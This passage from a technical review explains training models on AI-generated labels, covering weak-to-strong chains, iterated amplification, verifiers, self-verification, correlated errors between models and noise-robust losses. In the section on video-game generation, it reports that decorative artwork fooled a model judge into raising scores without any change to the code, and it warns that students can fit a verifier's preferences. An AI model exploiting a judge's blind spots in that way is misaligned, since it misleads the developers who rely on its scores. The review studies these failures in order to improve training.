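A chain can also pass labels from smaller models to larger ones, so that each student brings knowledge its labeller lacked. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested this on chess puzzles in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A small model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled them for the next, through three students of increasing size.

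This worked better than having the smallest model label data for the largest directly, especially with the largest students. Accuracy levelled off with direct labelling as the size difference between the models grew, but kept rising with two intermediate models. In preliminary tests, the chain brought only small gains on language classification and none in predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer.

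On chess, students recovered a large share of the performance gap when the labeller was only slightly smaller than the student, but a small share when it was much smaller. On the other tasks, the share did not fall as the difference in size grew. This may explain why splitting one large step into several helped more on chess than on the other tasks.

An invented example shows a benefit and a drawback of training in small steps, where each model labels data for the next larger one. Suppose the smallest model solves 20% of puzzles, and three larger ones would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on correct labels. If each student recovers 40% of the gap between its labeller's score and the score it would reach with correct labels, the three students solve 28%, 41% and 56%. If the smallest model instead labels data directly for the largest, and that student recovers 10% of the gap, it solves only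 26%. But over the small steps the gap grows from 20 points to 32 and then 39, because every labeller after the first solves fewer puzzles than it would have with correct labels.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a way to make the labeller stronger than the student without using a larger model. A person divides a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current student answer those, and the person combines the results. The student then trains on the combined answer. As the student improves, so do its copies, and together with the person they can answer harder questions.

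Errors may accumulate, because a wrong answer to an easy question can become part of the label for a harder one. For example, applying a permutation (a fixed reordering of items) 64 times can be split into two runs of 32, each of those into two runs of 16, and so on through six levels, down to single applications. Suppose the student adds an independent 1% chance of error to each answer at every level, and nobody corrects the errors. It would then be right on 99% of single applications and 97% of double ones, but only 28% of runs of 64.

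Christiano and colleagues trained students on five artificial tasks, including repeated permutations and finding distances in a network, and errors did not build up in this way. Students trained by amplification learned the tasks almost as well as those given ordinary training on correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. Amplification needed tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

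Two features of the method probably helped. The system kept generating new labels with the latest student, so once the student corrected an easy answer, later labels for harder questions could improve. Labels for the simplest questions didn't depend on the student, so they stayed reliable throughout training.

The tasks were also favourable because a fixed program took the person's place and always divided the questions correctly, and every question had one exact answer. People dividing up a messy question, such as one about economic policy, could make mistakes at every level, and these experiments do not test whether the process would correct them.

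## Filtering, checking and correcting the labels

Developers can limit a labeller's errors before training starts by checking its labels with a verifier, which may be a program or a model. The student then trains only on the labels the verifier accepts.

### What a filter delivers

Let a be the labeller's accuracy, t the share of right labels that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong labels that it accepts. Of all the labels, a fraction at is right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − a)f is wrong and accepted. The filter's precision, meaning the share of accepted labels that are right, is therefore

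precision = at / (at + (1 − a)f).

Suppose the labeller is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct labels. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong labels, precision is 82%. If it accepts 80% of the wrong labels, as it might if it makes the same mistakes as the labeller, precision is 63%, barely above the 60% without a filter.

Filtering multiplies the odds that a label is right by t/f. A verifier that rejects right and wrong labels equally often doesn't improve precision, however many it rejects. But a strict verifier can be useful. With t = 0.45 and f = 0.05, precision rises to 93%. That filter keeps 29% of the labels, compared with 66% for the first one, so the developer has to generate 2.3 times as many to fill the same training set.

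### Checks that run the label

Programs are among the easiest labels to check, because a computer can run them. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, trained Qwen3-14B to write complete video games from one-paragraph briefs. They first fine-tuned the model on 111 reference games. In each of three rounds, the latest model then wrote eight games per training brief. A verifier started each game in its engine and accepted it only if it launched without errors. The team then retrained the original model on the reference games plus the new ones the verifier accepted.

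For kinds of game that never appeared in training, the share that launched rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%. The improvement depended on the filter. A looser check accepted 887 of the first model's 888 games, although only 73 of them launched cleanly. When the team repeated the first round with this check and the same number of new games, the launch rate barely changed, at 8.6%.

The number of games that both launched and followed their brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100, according to a model judge that had no role in training. This was nearly a threefold gain, compared with nearly fivefold for launching alone, so the trained model improved most at what the verifier checked. Zhou and colleagues still preferred the launch check to a model judge, because the benchmark's own judge was easy to fool. Replacing plain coloured rectangles with randomly chosen artwork raised that judge's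 art score by about 80% without any change to the game's code.

A second experiment measured the value of precision. After light fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B solved 20.4% of 470 held-out programming problems at the first attempt. The team then trained the model further on 1,300 of its own programs, varying only the share that passed every test.

| Correct programs in the training set | Gain in problems solved (points) | Gain if proportional to precision |
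|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to precision. If the same held for the hypothetical filters above, the one with 82% precision would give about 82% of the gain from correct labels. The rule may not hold for other kinds of label. Kopiczko and colleagues' student model learned a lot from long reasoning traces with wrong answers, whereas a model may learn little from a short program that fails its tests.

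Zhou and colleagues also compared the verifier's two kinds of mistake, rejecting correct programs and accepting wrong ones, using training sets of equal size. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for every problem lowered the result by only 0.03 points, because the remaining correct programs could fill the training set. Making a quarter of the training set wrong programs lowered it by 1.58 points. For SFT, a developer who can generate extra samples should therefore prefer a verifier that is too strict to one that is too lenient. The same advice could fail in reinforcement learning, where a rejection acts as a penalty. When the verifier rejected a quarter of the correct solutions during reinforcement learning, training pushed the model away from programs that worked.

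### A model that checks its own answers

Many tasks have no test that a program can run. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had Qwen3 models write and check their own solutions to questions in mathematics, science and programming, without any reference answers. The model wrote eight solutions per question and put each one through three checks:

1. It guessed the question from the solution and compared the guess with the real question.
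2. It looked for errors of fact and logic.
3. It judged whether the solution was correct.

The team ran each check five times and kept a solution only if all 15 verdicts were passes. The table shows the average gain in points across two test sets for each subject.

| Student | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

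Qwen3-4B gained less in mathematics, 4.9 points instead of 8.4, when it only judged whether each solution was correct, again five times. Training on its own unfiltered programs made it worse at programming. But Zhang and colleagues saw large gains from unfiltered programs, so the effect of leaving out the filter probably depends on details such as the model and how it samples.

Repeating a check filters out wrong solutions that the model sometimes rejects, but not those that rest on a mistake it never detects. Suppose a right solution passes each verdict 97% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time. If the verdicts were independent, 63% of right solutions and 3.5% of wrong ones would pass all 15. With a labeller that is right 60% of the time, 96% of the solutions that passed would be right. If a fifth of the wrong solutions contained a mistake that the model never detects, those would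 always pass, and the figure would fall to 81%. Lee and Liang warn that training on self-generated data can reinforce systematic mistakes, fit the student to the verifier's preferences, and make it more confident in flawed reasoning.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models miss their own mistakes. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71% of the wrong answers. With the earlier values for a and t, that rate would give a precision of 66%.

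Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjustment for general leniency. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own. Having the model solve the question again without seeing its first answer did not help much, because in 79% of cases it repeated the mistake or gave a compatible answer. Medical images are an unfavourable case, since five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general image questions.

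### What a filter discards

Removing wrong labels can matter less when the developer wants variety. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had Qwen3-4B write five programs per problem, showing it the earlier attempts each time and asking for a different approach. They then fine-tuned the model on each program as though it had been written independently, to improve coverage, the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. They trained one student on all the programs and another only on those that passed the benchmark's tests, and evaluated both on problems held out from training.

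| Benchmark | Programs that passed | First attempt, unfiltered and filtered | Any of 100 attempts, unfiltered and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 276 of 410 | 75.7%, 76.7% | 95.6%, 95.7% |
| MBPP+ | 586 of 945 | 65.1%, 67.1% | 88.1%, 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 689 of 2,500 | 32.0%, 33.6% | 69.6%, 72.8% |

Filtering improved first-attempt accuracy by 1.1 to 2.0 points before rounding. It clearly changed coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts, only on DS-1000, where 72% of the programs were wrong. Even there, the unfiltered student's coverage was far above the untrained model's 52.3%. Wrong programs may still help coverage by teaching the student to try new algorithms.

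The comparison does not isolate the effect of wrong labels, because Fithian and colleagues did not replace the programs they discarded. The student trained on the filtered set therefore saw fewer examples, covering fewer problems. They also filtered the validation labels and kept each student's lowest-loss checkpoint, so the two checkpoints may come from different epochs. Selecting by lowest loss did no harm in this study, since coverage on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ was highest in the epoch with the lowest loss, although the epochs differed by only about one point.

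Filters tend to discard labels for hard problems. Of the 1,500 programming problems that Zhou and colleagues used for training, only 527 yielded a correct program in eight attempts, so about two thirds contributed nothing. A model that solves a problem half the time will almost always succeed at least once in eight attempts, but the chance falls to 34% if it solves the problem 5% of the time, and to 8% if it solves it 1% of the time. A student trained on the remaining labels therefore practises mostly what its labeller could already do.

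An imperfect verifier also has lower precision on harder questions. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, precision is 96% on questions that the labeller gets right 90% of the time, but only 25% on questions that it gets right 10% of the time. Reporting a single precision for the whole dataset hides this difference.

More attempts recover some hard problems if the verifier is precise. When Zhou and colleagues accepted only programs that passed every test, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 added 1.6 points, even with the size of the training set fixed. It added nothing measurable when they used programs that passed at least half the tests but not all. Further rounds also help, because a better labeller solves more problems. After one round of training, the number of problems with a correct program rose from 527 to 660.

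### Asking a second model

A verifier may miss the same mistakes as the labeller even if it comes from another company, because models often go wrong in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A strong verifier may therefore share more of a strong labeller's mistakes than a weak verifier would.

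Models can agree on wrong answers even more often in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models also share errors outside multiple choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

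The precision formula shows the drawback. Suppose a second model answers every question from scratch, and a program keeps only the labels that match its answers. A wrong label survives only if the second model gives the same wrong answer. Suppose also that the labeller is right 60% of the time, and that the second model confirms 90% of the labeller's right labels and is wrong on 70% of the questions the labeller got wrong.

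| Chance of the same answer when both are wrong | Share of wrong labels accepted (f) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.23 | 85% |
| 60% | 0.42 | 76% |
| 87% | 0.61 | 69% |

The second model improves the labels even in the last row. Several studies also find that checking with a second model works better than self-checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models gain little from verifying their own solutions and often gain more from a verifier of another family, though the gain shrinks as the two models' solutions become more alike. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), selecting answers by agreement among models from different families worked better than having a single model judge its own candidates, on all seven benchmarks.

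Models may also differ more when they judge work than when they answer questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models decide whether pieces of work met written criteria. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, partly because some models were strict and others permissive. This low overlap does not prove that the errors were independent, because two models that each erred independently on 20% of items would share only 11% of their combined errors.

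In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this combination did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model.

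### Training on doubtful labels without trusting them fully

When only part of a label is wrong, discarding the whole example wastes the correct part. The method in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* instead drops individual tokens from the loss. During training, it finds the tokens where the student's prediction differs from the label and uses the student's confidence to decide which of them to drop. It fits separate confidence thresholds for different kinds of disagreement, such as when the student predicts that a word is a name but the word isn't labelled as one.

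The reported gains of 0.8 to 2.0 F1 points come from the variant that did best on each dataset. With a small student, DistilBERT, the variant aimed at missed names gained 1.1 points on texts about diseases and chemicals but lost 0.2 on news. The variant aimed at wrongly marked names gained 2.0 on news but lost 2.1 on OntoNotes. Using a single threshold for all disagreements was worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets, and on one set of labels it cut F1 from 70.1 to 61.3. On one set of Wikigold labels, every variant did worse than ordinary training. A student's predictions also differ from correct labels that it has not yet learned, and masking those labels removes the examples it most needs to learn from.

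In 9 of 12 sets of labels, the variant aimed at the labeller's most common kind of error performed best. A developer needs some trusted labels to identify that kind of error.

Another option is to let the labeller express doubt. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, asked GPT-3.5 for every class that might fit a text, and trained a small model, RoBERTa, to choose among them. The training target starts out evenly divided among the candidates and then follows the student's own predictions. If s is the set of candidates and pⱼ the student's current probability for class j, the new target for each j in s is

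qⱼ = pⱼ / Σₖ∈ₛ pₖ.

For example, if the candidates are "place" and "thing" and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the targets become 0.83 and 0.17. The method also sets aside examples where the student's most probable class is not a candidate, until the student is very confident.

On TREC, which sorts questions by what they ask about, GPT-3.5's label was right 71% of the time when it gave only one. When it could give several, it gave 1.7 per question on average, and these included the right one 89% of the time. A student model trained on these sets of labels reached 87.8% accuracy on test questions, compared with 81.0% for one trained on single labels. Across six datasets, the average gain was 2.6 points.

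When Xia and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, the labeller, to pick from its own candidate labels, its average accuracy on the training texts was 3.9 points lower than the student's. Wrong candidates tend to cancel out if they vary from text to text, but not if the same wrong class regularly appears with the right one. The method therefore leaves systematic errors largely in place, which may be why students trained on human labels still did 17 points better on banking questions.

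Burns and colleagues' confidence loss of 2023 goes further and lets the student overrule the label. In simplified form, the loss is

(1 − α) × loss on the labeller's label + α × loss on the student's own current answer.

Suppose the labeller assigns an example the label A, while the student gives B a probability of 90%. For this example alone, the combined loss is lowest when the student gives B a probability of α. The student therefore keeps answering B if α = 0.75, but would eventually switch to A if α = 0.25.

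With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this loss raised the typical PGR in Burns and colleagues' language classification experiments from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was much larger than the labeller, it also reduced the advantage of choosing checkpoints with true labels instead of the labeller's from about 15 points of PGR to about 5. For smaller students, the loss performed slightly worse than ordinary training.

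The method assumes that a confident student is usually right when it contradicts its labeller. That was plausible for students much stronger than their labellers, but it is less plausible for a small student of a large model. The method also gives no protection against mistakes that both models make. Kim and colleagues later found that accurate models share more of their errors, which suggests that these shared mistakes may become more common as labellers improve.

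### Spending a small budget of trusted labels

Suppose a labeller has written 10,000 labels, 85% of them right, and a developer can pay experts to check 500. The table compares four uses of the money. The last one assumes that some signal, such as disagreement with a second model, can pick out 500 labels of which 60% are wrong.

| Use of the 500 checks | What the developer gets |
|---|---|
| Measure the labeller | Its accuracy to within about 3 points, and some 75 mistakes to study |
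| Choose a checkpoint | Detection of differences of about 2.5 points, if the two checkpoints disagree on 8% of items |
| Train on them | 500 correct examples |
| Correct suspicious labels | 300 mistakes fixed, which raises the labels' accuracy from 85% to 88% |

Choosing a checkpoint looks like the weakest use of trusted labels if the candidates are similar, as late checkpoints from the same run often are. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training on trusted labels also worked better than using them for selection, although 500 correct examples may add less when the other labels come from a strong labeller than when they come from crude rules.

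Measuring the labeller's mistakes is more useful than the table shows. If 40 of the 75 mistakes are of one kind, the developer can change the labeller's prompt or, as in the chess project, write a program that catches that mistake in all the labels. The same sample also shows which tokens a masking loss should target and whether another labeller would be better.

A developer who uses a filter should also check a random sample of the labels it accepts. This measures the filter's precision directly, so the developer doesn't need to estimate t and f separately. With a sample of 100, a precision of 82% has a standard error of 3.8 points. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge model's errors against true labels for each model it judges, since a judge tends to overrate weaker models that share its mistakes.

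In this example, correcting suspicious labels fixes four times as many mistakes as checking 500 labels at random, which would find about 75. It also avoids the main fault of masking, because an expert keeps any suspicious label that turns out to be correct. But disagreement between models never reveals a mistake that both of them make. To find those mistakes, the developer has to use some of the checks on labels drawn at random, including ones on which every model agrees.
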